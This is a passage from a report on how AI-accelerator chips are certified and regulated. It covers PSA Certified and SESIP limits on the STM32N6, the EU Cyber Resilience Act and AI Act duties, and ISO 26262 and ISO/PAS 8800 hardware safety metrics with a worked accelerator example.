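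The profile uses "platform" to mean the component under evaluation and "application" to mean everything outside the evaluation, which can confuse readers who know these words from phones. In a chip with a certified cryptographic engine, the "application" could include the main processor and the neural accelerator.

### A certified chip with a neural accelerator

The public lists include chips with neural accelerators, such as the STM32N65x from STMicroelectronics, a microcontroller for recognising images and sounds inside the device. PSA Certified's *STM32N65x Arm®‑based 32-bit MCU* describes 4.2 megabytes of memory and an accelerator called Neural-ART, which runs at 1 GHz and performs up to 600 billion operations per second. The chip received SESIP level 3 and PSA Certified Level 3 in April 2025, both after testing by the laboratory Riscure.

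"Level 3" on the PSA certificate covers only the functions that STMicroelectronics chose to claim, because the "certification type" is JSADEN018, the component profile. A buyer could still easily conclude that the accelerator passed too, since the certificate lists the whole microcontroller as the certified product, in hardware version 2.0 with version 5.1 of the boot ROM, the permanent code that runs first.

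STMicroelectronics' manual for the certified chip, *STM32N6xx security guidance for SESIP level 3 certification* (2025), covers the functions that matter for the certificate: secure boot, cryptographic engines, random numbers, key storage and the fuses that hold secrets permanently. It places the company's software packages outside the target of evaluation. A separate document, the security target, sets the exact boundary, so the accelerator's circuits may lie physically inside that boundary. Even then, the laboratory would have had no claimed function under which to test the accelerator's arithmetic. The side-channel protection that the manual describes applies to the cryptographic engines and would not stop someone from learning a network's structure from the accelerator's electromagnetic emissions.

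The accelerator's memory has a similar limitation. The chip has hardware firewalls that can reserve areas of memory for particular software or circuits, but they stay in their default state in the certified configuration, so the first program that the boot ROM accepts can reach everything on the chip. To keep the code that handles the network connection out of the model's memory, for example, a device maker has to set up the firewalls itself.

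The boot ROM checks the signature of the first program it loads, so a model small enough to be part of that program would also be protected. Makers of camera devices usually need more room and keep the weights in a separate flash memory chip. The boot ROM does not check them there, so the device maker's own software must. Otherwise, an attacker who can rewrite the flash chip can replace the model without touching any certified function.

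The STM32N6 has a feature designed for this problem. According to *System security*, a chapter of its reference manual, encryption engines on the accelerator's connections to memory let a device store AI data in encrypted form. But such hardware depends on the software that drives it. In November 2025, STMicroelectronics published an advisory, *STM32Cube software MCE driver encryption with zero value key in STM32N6*, about a memory-encryption driver that used a key of all zeros, which provides no secrecy because anyone can guess it. The driver belongs to a software package, so the flaw was outside the boot ROM, which Riscure had examined seven months earlier.

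### Other AI chips on the lists

The certificate's boundary is clearer for NXP's i.MX 93 processor. PSA Certified's *i.MX93 EdgeLock Secure Enclave* lists only the enclave, a separate security unit on the chip, as the certified product. NXP's *EdgeLock® Secure Enclave and Crypto Accelerators* describes the unit as physically isolated, with its own processor core and memory, and NXP's block diagram shows the neural accelerator as a different block. A buyer can tell from the product name that the certificate does not cover the accelerator. The enclave was also certified under the full Level 3 profile, so NXP could not leave out functions as freely as STMicroelectronics could.

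The certificate for the HX6538 carries the name of the whole chip, which Himax sells for battery-powered AI devices. PSA Certified's *HX6538 (WE2)* lists versions for the hardware and for Trusted Firmware-M, an open-source implementation of root-of-trust software, but not for Himax's AI software or any model. At Level 2, the tests cover basic software attacks, so the certificate doesn't show whether the chip would resist someone who opens the device and probes it.

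Certificates can include marketing text. In July 2026 PSA Certified (2026) issued a Level 3 certificate that describes a family of STMicroelectronics processors as having "advanced edge AI capabilities", meaning AI that runs on the device instead of in a data centre. This phrase refers to what the processors are for, but the laboratory's task was to evaluate their root of trust.

### What the device maker has to do

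A device maker can reuse a chip's evaluation much as in a composite evaluation under Common Criteria, but the conditions are strict. STMicroelectronics tells customers in *Cyber security information for certified products* to check that the product version, configuration and guidance they use match those the certificate covers.

The STM32N6 does not leave the factory in its certified configuration. As delivered, it checks the signature on the first program but runs the program even if the signature is wrong. To reach the certified configuration, the device maker must complete six steps in a secure place. It generates eight pairs of keys, stores a fingerprint of the public keys in the chip's fuses, sets a password for returning faulty chips, signs its software, loads it, and blows further fuses that lock the chip. The chip then rejects any first program without a valid signature. It also refuses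 older software versions, so an attacker cannot reinstall one with a known flaw, but it can record only 32 version changes.

The customer is also responsible for some of the resistance to physical attack. To reach the certified level against fault injection, the programmer must run sensitive operations twice and compare the results, insert random delays, and check that the program has not skipped a step. For example, software that encrypts data must decrypt the result and compare it with the original. The chip's tamper sensors are off by default, and the certification does not require anyone to switch them on. A camera with a certified chip may therefore lack protections that the chip's Level 3 result depends on, and a buyer cannot tell this from the certificate alone.

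### National labels for finished devices

Consumers rarely see the chip's certificate, so some governments have created labels for the finished product. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020 with four levels. The first covers basics such as unique default passwords and software updates, and the second adds secure development. At the third, a laboratory analyses the software, and at the fourth it also tries to break into the device. The scheme is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which need at least the first level.

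Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency opened a voluntary scheme, JC-STAR, in March 2025. It also has four levels: makers declare their own compliance at the lower two, and independent evaluators assess products at the upper two. The US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for the US Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024. The mark is voluntary and has a single level, and accredited laboratories do the testing.

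A chip certificate can supply part of the evidence for such a label, for instance that the device accepts only genuine firmware. The rest depends on the device maker's software, which sets the default password and controls what data leaves the home. The three schemes started with general requirements for connected products, such as those on passwords, updates and data protection. None was specific to AI, so a doorbell camera that recognises faces had to meet the same requirements as one that only records video.

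## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act: legal duties for chips and the products that contain them

Nearly all the certificates and labels described so far are optional for makers of chips and devices, but two EU laws impose legal duties. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for almost every product that can connect to another device, including chips sold on their own. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, so it affects a chip mainly through the product that contains it.

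### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to "products with digital elements" whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. A physical link is enough, so the act covers an accelerator that exchanges data only with its host computer. A component counts as a product if its maker sells it separately.

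The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, products under the EU's vehicle-safety rules, certified aviation equipment, and products developed exclusively for defence or national security. It applies only to products supplied on the EU market. If a cloud company designs an accelerator for its own data centres and sells only computing time on it, the act probably does not apply, because customers never receive the chip. Cloud services mostly come under a separate EU law on network security.

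Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and meet the requirements that apply to that product. The manufacturer may not sell it with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must protect its data, including any model weights, against theft and unauthorised changes, and it must allow updates. The manufacturer also has to keep a list of the software components, and must fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter.

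A product must also be secure in its default configuration, unless the manufacturer has agreed otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. Chips like the STM32N6 might not meet this requirement, because the STM32N6 will run a program with an invalid signature when it leaves the factory. The act does not settle whether the requirement applies before the device maker has loaded its own keys. STMicroelectronics could argue that it does not, since until then the chip has nothing to check a signature against.

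Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then have to meet its requirements only if they are substantially modified. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, including those affecting older products, with a first warning within 24 hours. A manufacturer that breaks the main rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

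### Four classes of product

How strictly a product is assessed depends on its class. The act uses the terms "important" and "critical", and "ordinary" here means all other products.

| Class | Chips in the class | How the manufacturer shows conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chips without security-related functions | Self-assessment |
| Important, class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers, ASICs and FPGAs "with security-related functionalities" | Self-assessment if the manufacturer fully applies a harmonised standard or an equivalent; otherwise a third party |
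| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | A third party, or a European certificate at level "substantial" or higher |
| Critical | Smart cards and similar devices, including secure elements | The same as class II, until the Commission makes a European certificate compulsory |

An ASIC is a chip designed for one function, and an FPGA is a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that products following it meet the requirements it covers. The "equivalents" in class I are technical specifications that the Commission adopts itself and European certificates at level "substantial" or higher.

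The third party is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for this work. It can examine the product's design and samples, after which the manufacturer is responsible for making every unit the same way. Alternatively, it can audit the manufacturer's whole quality system.

The EUCC is the obvious European certificate for a chip, but the Commission has to specify in a further act which schemes can replace the third-party assessment. SESIP and PSA Certified are not European schemes in this legal sense. A chip maker can include test reports from these schemes in its technical file, but their certificates do not create a presumption of conformity.

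A product's class depends on its "core functionality", and building in a component from a higher class does not change it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), which defines the categories, gives the example of a smartphone. The phone contains an operating system and often a password manager, both of which are class I products, but it generally belongs to neither category. Similarly, adding a secure element to a thermostat does not make it a critical product. A home security camera is in class I whatever chip it contains, because the Cyber Resilience Act lists such cameras by name.

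### How the annexes define the chips

The Commission defines microprocessors as chips that "carry out central processing functions relying on external memory and peripherals". Microcontrollers do the same with memory on the chip, and an ASIC is "fully or partially custom-designed to perform a specific function". Any of these chips is in class I only if it also offers security functions, such as encryption, secure key storage or a protected area for running sensitive code, "that aim to secure other products, networks or services beyond" the chip.

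A tamper-resistant microprocessor or microcontroller has the same functions and is also "designed to provide protection of AVA_VAN level 2 or 3". Secure elements start at AVA_VAN.4 and can be separate chips or part of a larger one. These definitions depend on how strong an attacker the chip was designed to resist, so a maker cannot avoid class II by never having the chip evaluated.

The lists of important and critical products have no entry for a tamper-resistant ASIC.

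### Where an AI accelerator would fall

None of the definitions mentions AI accelerators or GPUs, so the classification below is an interpretation of the wording. A national authority could interpret it differently.

An accelerator that only does calculations and has no keys or encryption is an ordinary product. Its maker can assess it without a third party, but it must still meet all applicable requirements.

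A data-centre accelerator that encrypts customers' data, keeps customers apart and signs attestations is very probably in class I, because those functions protect the cloud service and its users, which are "beyond" the chip. Google's TPU easily fits the definition of an ASIC. A GPU is harder to classify because it runs many kinds of program, as a microprocessor does, but the host's main processor does the "central processing". The distinction doesn't matter for most GPUs, since microprocessors and ASICs with security functions are both in class I. It matters if the maker designs the GPU to resist tampering at AVA_VAN.2 or 3. The GPU would then need a third-party assessment or a European certificate if it counted as a microprocessor, but would stay in class I if it counted as an ASIC.

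The class I entries describe chips whose main job is processing and which "additionally" provide security functions, and this is a fair description of a modern data-centre accelerator. The maker would therefore have a weak case for arguing that an accelerator's core functionality is arithmetic and that its security functions are as incidental as the password manager in a phone.

An accelerator whose only protection is secure boot is the hardest to classify. If secure boot protects only the accelerator's own firmware and nothing beyond the chip, the accelerator is arguably an ordinary product. But the definition gives a "secure boot chain" as an example, so an authority could instead put the accelerator in class I.

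Microcontrollers with a built-in neural accelerator may face stricter rules than the much more powerful chips in data centres. The STM32N6 is a microcontroller with security functions, and its PSA Certified Level 3 result covers physical attackers with "enhanced-basic" potential, which corresponds to AVA_VAN.3. It therefore looks like a candidate for class II. The neural accelerator does not affect its class.

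### The missing standard for ASICs

Self-assessment in class I depends on harmonised standards, which are late. According to Compliance & Risks, a company that sells compliance software, the European standards bodies agreed in April 2025 to write 41 standards for the act by the third quarter of 2026. The British Standards Institution counts 26 that cover particular product categories.

The chip standards are the work of CLC/TC 47X, CENELEC's committee on semiconductors and trusted chips. It has three drafts:

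- prEN 50765 covers microprocessors and microcontrollers with security functions, at AVA_VAN.1 or with no AVA_VAN claim. Its working group builds on SESIP and wants manufacturers to be able to assess themselves, according to iTeh Standards' *CLC/TC 47X/WG 01*, an entry in an online catalogue of standards.
- prEN 50766 covers tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers at AVA_VAN.2 and 3, for assessment by a third party.
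- prEN 50764 covers smart-card chips and secure elements at AVA_VAN.4 and 5, and uses the methods of Common Criteria and the EUCC.

The third draft also compares existing protection profiles, including the one behind Infineon's certificate, with the act's requirements and adds the requirements they do not cover. The drafts' published scopes do not mention neural-network units.

The public consultation on all three drafts had ended by April 2026. CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) gives 10 February 2027 as the publication date for the class I draft, and the catalogue shows the same date for the other two. That leaves the Commission ten months to assess the standards and publish their references before the act applies. If that takes longer, makers of class I chips will have to go to a notified body, because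 the act requires third-party assessment wherever no suitable standard or certificate exists. Member states only have to "strive" to have enough notified bodies by December 2026.

ASICs are in a worse position. The Commission's request should include a standard for ASICs and FPGAs, because the act has 26 categories of important and critical products and there are also 26 product-specific standards. But the list of drafts in iTeh Standards' *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* doesn't include one. Unless one appears, the maker of a data-centre accelerator in class I will need a notified body or a European certificate, even though class I was meant to allow self-assessment.

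### The Chips Act

The phrase "trusted chips" comes from the EU's Chips Act of 2023, which is mainly about funding chip production and preparing for shortages. CENELEC's *CLC/TC 47X Business Plan* (2023) traces the committee's origins to that act and to an EU-funded project on "standards for the certification of chips in terms of security, authenticity, reliability".

So far, that ambition has led to draft standards, but the Chips Act has not set up a scheme for certifying chips as trusted. In its request for standards, the European Commission mentions trusted chips only as one of several groups of products that must meet the Cyber Resilience Act as well as their own rules. A trusted chip would therefore have to meet the same Cyber Resilience Act requirements as any other chip.

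The EU plans to revise the Chips Act. According to a document that the Council of the European Union circulated in 2026, the EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. This argument is about supply, and although the revision could still provide for a certificate, buyers cannot plan on one.

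### When AI in a product is high-risk

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must require a third party to assess the product. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property.

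A lift might use a camera and AI to detect people in the doorway. This AI is high-risk because it is a safety component, since the door could close on someone if it failed, and because EU law already requires a third party to assess lifts. Another AI system in the same lift might predict which floor the lift should wait on to save energy. That system is not a safety component, because its failure would inconvenience people but not endanger them. Real cases are often less clear, and the Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026.

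An AI system is also high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment and law enforcement.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The table shows the amendment's dates and how the act treats different products, as described in The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

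| Type of AI system | Examples | High-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Used for a purpose in Annex III | Biometrics, critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product in Annex I, Section A | Medical devices, toys, lifts, radio equipment | From 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a product in Annex I, Section B | Motor vehicles, civil aviation, rail | Mainly through each sector's own laws |

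The National Law Review lists machinery among the products with the August 2028 date, but the Omnibus also amended the EU's Machinery Regulation, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes. A maker of factory robots therefore has to read both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation as amended.

Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the harmonised standards were late, but the new dates in the Omnibus are fixed, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. A system already on the market has to comply only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to The Legal 500, this is assessed for each type and model, which suggests that a company can keep selling an unchanged model.

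The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the vehicle-safety rules, but it probably still applies to a general-purpose processor that a chip maker sells to carmakers and other customers. The AI Act leaves AI in cars mostly to car-specific legislation, so an AI system that brakes for pedestrians does not have to meet the Act's Article 15 directly.

### What Article 15 asks

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their life, but it sets no numerical thresholds. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must state in the instructions the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

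The declared accuracy should be that of the system as the customer receives it. If engineers have compressed a model to 8 bits for a camera's chip, the figure should be for the compressed version.

Robustness means that the system copes as well as possible with errors, faults and inconsistencies inside or around it. Under the article, providers can achieve this through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. The article does not mention hardware, but a faulty arithmetic circuit is a fault inside the system, so a provider would find it hard to justify ignoring silent data corruption in a safety component. The lift maker could keep an ordinary light barrier in the doorway in case the camera's chip calculates wrongly.

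Cybersecurity under Article 15 of the AI Act includes protection against attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning (corrupting the training data or the model), inputs that mislead the model, and attacks on the confidentiality of the model or its data.

### How one law counts for the other

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The provider has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

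If the lift camera can connect to a network, a newly marketed camera must meet the Cyber Resilience Act from 11 December 2027, and so must the processor inside it, for which the chip maker is responsible. From 2 August 2028 the AI system must also meet Article 15 of the AI Act. The camera's security evidence then counts under both laws, but the lift maker still has to measure how reliably the camera detects people.

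The AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers the requirements of both acts, and one notified body can check both if it is competent to do so. For important and critical products, however, if the AI Act would let the provider assess itself but the Cyber Resilience Act requires a third party, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure applies to the security requirements. Otherwise, a manufacturer could avoid a third-party security assessment by adding high-risk AI to its product.

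Makers of medical devices cannot rely on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to show cybersecurity under Article 15 of the AI Act, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes their products. A certificate from a European cybersecurity scheme can count instead, but only for the requirements it covers and only once the Commission has published a reference to the scheme.

### Whether either law requires a test of the chip

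The Cyber Resilience Act requires every manufacturer to test its product's security regularly and to keep the test reports in its technical file, but it does not prescribe particular tests. A chip maker that assesses itself decides from its own risk assessment whether to try side-channel attacks or fault injection. Most accelerators sit in locked data centres, so a maker could reasonably conclude that physical attacks are a minor risk and do little testing against them.

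When a notified body assesses a product, the amount of independent testing depends on the route. In a type examination, the body checks the documents, examines "specimens of one or more critical parts of the product" and carries out "appropriate examinations and tests". For a chip, the critical part could be the root of trust alone. In a quality audit, the body visits the manufacturer and reviews its procedures, its test records and the file for one model in each category. It may never test a chip. Only the EUCC route guarantees that an independent laboratory attacks the chip.

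Buyers will see little of this. From December 2027, the chip carries the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and household appliances. The notified body's number appears beside the mark only after a quality audit. After a type examination, buyers have to look for the body's name in the declaration of conformity, and the body may publish its report only if the manufacturer agrees.

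The AI Act does not regulate chips as such, since a chip without a model is not an AI system, but its rules for high-risk systems affect chips indirectly. The provider of such a system must describe the intended hardware in its technical documentation and have a written agreement with component suppliers about the information and help it needs from them. A lift maker could use that agreement to demand fault data from the chip maker, but the act does not oblige the lift maker to ask for any particular test.

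Testing the finished product would catch a model that loses too much accuracy when engineers compress it, but would rarely catch a defective chip. If one device in 1,000 had the kind of silent fault that Meta reported in its data centres, a provider who tested ten devices would have about a 1% chance of including a faulty one.

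## ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800: functional safety of automotive AI chips

Tests of a few finished products rarely catch a defective chip, so car engineers also calculate how often the hardware could fail dangerously, following ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. The standard is voluntary, but Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) describes it as deeply embedded in how chip designers, suppliers and carmakers design and certify their products. The 2018 edition added guidance on semiconductors. In late 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends the approach to AI.

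### From a hazard to an ASIL

Engineers start with the vehicle, listing the ways a function could malfunction and rating each resulting event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure (E1 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

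A table in the standard converts these ratings into an ASIL. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table. If none of the three ratings is zero, adding them up gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, meaning the company's ordinary quality controls are enough.

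If an emergency braking system brakes hard on a motorway for a pedestrian who isn't there, engineers might rate severity S3 because a rear-end collision could kill, exposure E4 because motorway driving is common, and controllability C2 because most drivers behind would manage to stop. The ratings add up to 9, so the function needs ASIL C.

The same neural network, on the same chip, can need a higher ASIL in a more automated car, because the controllability rating (C) depends on whether the driver can take over. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rates the failures of a camera-based network in cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. It rates slow perception C3, because the driver has no time to take over, but detecting obstacles that aren't there C2, because the driver might regain control.

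### What a chip maker has to do

A chip maker usually doesn't know which cars its product will end up in, so ISO 26262 lets it develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The chip maker assumes a set of safety requirements and an ASIL, designs for those, and records the assumptions in a safety manual. The carmaker then has to check that the assumptions hold in the vehicle.

The chip maker then works out how often each part of the chip could fail and what would happen. Where a failure would be dangerous, the maker adds a safety mechanism, a circuit or program that detects the fault and either corrects it or puts the system into a safe state. Two common mechanisms are error-correcting memory and lockstep, in which a comparator checks two processor cores against each other, as in Infineon's smart-card chip. If the cores share a clock or power supply, one disturbance can cause the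 same error in both, which the comparator would miss, so designers often run one core a few clock cycles behind the other.

Duplicating the compute cores of an AI accelerator is expensive because they take up much of the chip. A cheaper method is a self-test, in which the cores process known inputs between camera images and the chip compares the results with stored answers.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of a part's dangerous faults that a safety mechanism catches. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) gives the example of a circuit that drives the motor in a car's power steering. The circuit fails dangerously at a rate of 28 FIT, where one FIT ("failure in time") is one failure in a billion hours. A check that cuts the power when the current looks implausible catches an estimated 90% of these failures, leaving 2.8 FIT undetected.

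To support a coverage figure, engineers deliberately introduce faults, usually in simulation, and count how many the mechanism catches. This is called fault injection, like the attack, but here the aim is to imitate random faults. According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), diagnostic coverage often decides whether a chip reaches its ASIL, but testing every possible fault in a complex car chip is impractical. The paper proposes training an AI system to choose which fault to inject next.

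### The three hardware measures

ISO 26262 distinguishes faults by how they could cause harm. A single-point fault occurs in a part without any safety mechanism and leads directly to danger. A residual fault is one that a part's safety mechanism misses. A latent fault does no harm by itself and goes unnoticed, but becomes dangerous when a second fault occurs. For example, if the comparator in a lockstep pair breaks, the chip keeps working normally until one of the cores also fails.

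Let *T* be the total failure rate of all safety-related hardware, *U* the combined rate of single-point and residual faults, and *L* the rate of latent faults. The three measures are then:

- The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is 1 − *U*/*T*, the share of faults that cannot cause danger directly.
- The latent fault metric (LFM) is 1 − *L*/(*T* − *U*), the share of the remaining faults that do not stay hidden.
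- The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average rate per hour at which hardware faults cause the danger. It is roughly *U*, plus a usually tiny amount for pairs of faults.

| Measure | Target for ASIL B | Target for ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| SPFM | At least 90% | At least 99% |
| LFM | At least 60% | At least 90% |
| PMHF | Below 100 FIT | Below 10 FIT |

The targets are recommended at ASIL B and required at ASIL D, and ASIL A has none. A rate of 10 FIT is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques* gives a car's lifetime running time as 9,500 hours, and at 10 FIT about one car in 10,500 would experience such a failure in that time.

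The PMHF target covers the whole function, from the camera to the brakes, so the chip can use only part of it. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit with 3 FIT, which would leave 7 of the 10 FIT allowed at ASIL D for everything else.

A chip with a low failure rate can still miss an ISO 26262 target. Texas Instruments (2021) published estimates for the TCAN1167-Q1, a chip without AI that connects electronic units to a car's internal network. Its PMHF of 3.67 FIT is well within the limit for ASIL D, and its LFM of 90.37% also meets the ASIL D target. But its SPFM of 80.75% is below the target for ASIL B. The SPFM is a proportion, so a low overall failure rate doesn't improve it. A carmaker that uses the chip may have to add checks elsewhere in the car.

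### An invented accelerator

The accelerator in this example processes camera images for pedestrian braking. All the figures are invented, and for now they cover only permanent faults, such as a worn-out transistor.

| Part | Failure rate (FIT) | Safety mechanism | Coverage | Single-point and residual (FIT) | Latent (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cores | 100 | Self-test between images | 90% | 10.0 | 0 |
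| On-chip memory | 60 | Error correction, with no error log | 99% | 0.6 | 59.4 |
| Control processors | 30 | Lockstep | 99% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Checking circuits | 10 | Test at start-up | 90% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 200 | | | 10.9 | 60.4 |

The SPFM is 1 − 10.9/200, or 94.6%. The LFM is 1 − 60.4/189.1, or 68.1%, and the PMHF is about 10.9 FIT. The accelerator meets all three targets for ASIL B and misses all three for ASIL D.

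The LFM is low because the memory corrects errors without reporting them. A broken memory cell therefore remains unnoticed until a second fault in the same place makes the error uncorrectable. If the chip logs the errors and alerts the car's control system, the latent fault rate falls to 1 FIT and the LFM rises to 99.5%.

The SPFM and PMHF are harder to improve, because the compute cores account for most of the dangerous faults. To raise the SPFM to 99%, the self-test would have to catch 98.9% of the cores' faults instead of 90%. The maker could instead duplicate the cores and compare every result. If the comparison catches 99% of faults, *U* falls to 1.9 FIT. The extra cores raise *T* to 300 FIT, so the SPFM is 99.4% and the accelerator meets all the targets for ASIL D. However, a chip with more parts breaks down more often, so pedestrian braking would switch itself off more often.

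Stray particles also cause temporary faults by flipping bits. Suppose these faults add another 100 FIT in the original, unduplicated cores. A self-test between images misses them because they are gone by the time it runs. Texas Instruments assumes by default that half of the temporary faults in digital logic are harmless. On that assumption, *U* rises by 50 FIT and the SPFM falls to 79.7%, so the accelerator now fails even ASIL B. If simulations showed that 90% of the flips were harmless, the SPFM would be 93.0% and the accelerator would meet ASIL B again.

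That share is hard to estimate in advance because it depends on the neural network. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) tested an accelerator for satellites that can run its calculations redundantly, with 100,000 simulated faults in each scenario. Faults corrupted the memory more often during 3×3 convolutions, a common image-processing step, because these keep more of the arithmetic circuits busy. A chip maker who does not know which network the carmaker will load therefore has to make a cautious assumption or publish figures for particular networks.

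Engineers have to repeat the calculation whenever the design changes. They often keep it in a spreadsheet. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a tool that recalculates the SPFM and shows when the design misses its target.

The results can be no more accurate than the failure rates used to calculate them. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques* warns that reliability data for electronic components vary widely and that analysts tend to treat failures as independent when they are not. The calculation would count silent data corruption as a residual fault only if the chip maker's failure rates included the defects that cause it.

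### Design errors and design tools

None of the three measures covers mistakes in the design, which affect every copy of a chip. ISO 26262 deals with these through rules for the development process, such as tracing each safety requirement to a test, and through an independent assessment. The assessor must be more independent at higher ASILs but may belong to another department of the same company. The standard doesn't require a certificate.

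Companies often want a certificate anyway. In November 2026 Hyundai and Kia received one from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland for the way they develop their own car chips. The review covered process definitions, responsibilities, templates and checklists, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai, Kia win int'l certification for in-house chip development process* (2026). The certificate is evidence that the companies work methodically, but it does not cover any particular chip.

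Design software can introduce errors too, so ISO 26262 requires companies to judge how far they can trust their tools. They first ask whether a malfunction in the tool could put an error into the product or hide an existing one. If it could, they estimate how likely they are to prevent or notice it. A tool gets confidence level 1, which requires no further evidence, if it cannot introduce or hide errors or if the company would very probably prevent or notice them. A medium chance of doing so gives level 2, and a low chance gives level 3.

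Tools at levels 2 and 3 need qualification, which means evidence that they are reliable enough. For ASIL D, the standard most strongly recommends that the company test the tool for its intended purpose or use one developed under a safety standard. At lower ASILs, it recommends more strongly than at ASIL D that the company rely on the tool's good record in earlier projects or an evaluation of the tool maker's development process.

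For example, an error in the compiler that translates a neural network for a chip could make the chip run the wrong calculation. If engineers compare the compiled network's answers with the original's on many images, they will notice most errors but might miss one that affects only rare inputs, so level 2 would be reasonable. Without this comparison, they would have to choose level 3. A tool maker's certificate is therefore useful only to customers who use the tool as the certificate describes. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that writes parts of a chip's design.

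### Where ISO/PAS 8800 takes over

A car can miss a pedestrian even when nothing in it is broken. Low sun may blind the camera, or the neural network may have been trained on too few examples of pedestrians at night. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. But Pavlitska and colleagues point out that neither it nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

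ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to be used with both standards. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. According to Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the AI system as a whole, while ISO 26262 covers the vehicle function, all parts without AI, and ordinary software that prepares the model's input or processes its output.

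Under this division, ISO 26262 still covers an accelerator's random faults. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had already made a similar distinction. It classes a random change to a connection in a running neural network as a conventional fault in the underlying platform, and faults in the network's structure, learning algorithm or training data as specific to machine learning.

For the AI system, ISO/PAS 8800 adds several kinds of work:

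- **Safety requirements.** Developers translate the vehicle's safety needs into measurable requirements for the AI.
- **Data.** They link each safety requirement to requirements for the datasets, in both directions, and look for gaps in the data that could affect safety.
- **Safety analysis.** They look for the causes of AI errors and change the model, the data or the requirements accordingly.
- **Assurance argument.** They build a structured case for why the evidence shows that the system is safe enough.

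Developers also have to monitor the system on the road and approve it again after changes.

Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of such requirements for an AI system that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The system must be right at least 99% of the time, and its accuracy must not fall by 1% or more when the satellite position is off by 5 metres. If its confidence drops below 0.80, it must ask the car to alert the driver and slow down within 100 milliseconds. The numbers are illustrative, but a test could check each of them.

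The same paper criticises carmakers for often rating AI components, including accelerators, as QM and then doing no further safety analysis. A QM rating also means that the chip's hardware doesn't have to meet any of the three targets. In the paper's example, the system wrongly offers hands-off driving on a road near a motorway. The ratings are S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so the function is QM. ISO 21448 still requires further analysis, because both severity and controllability are above zero. The authors, who are arguing for more analysis of such parts, work for the chip company Qualcomm.

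### The battery case study

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE applied the two documents to a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, in which heat causes more heating.

The network sits in a "safety cage", where a simpler monitor without AI watches the voltage and temperature and blocks the network's estimate if it could lead to danger. The monitor comes under ISO 26262, and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers can then apply the strictest requirements to the monitor, but only if it can intervene in every dangerous failure of the network. Otherwise the network has to meet some of the safety requirements itself.

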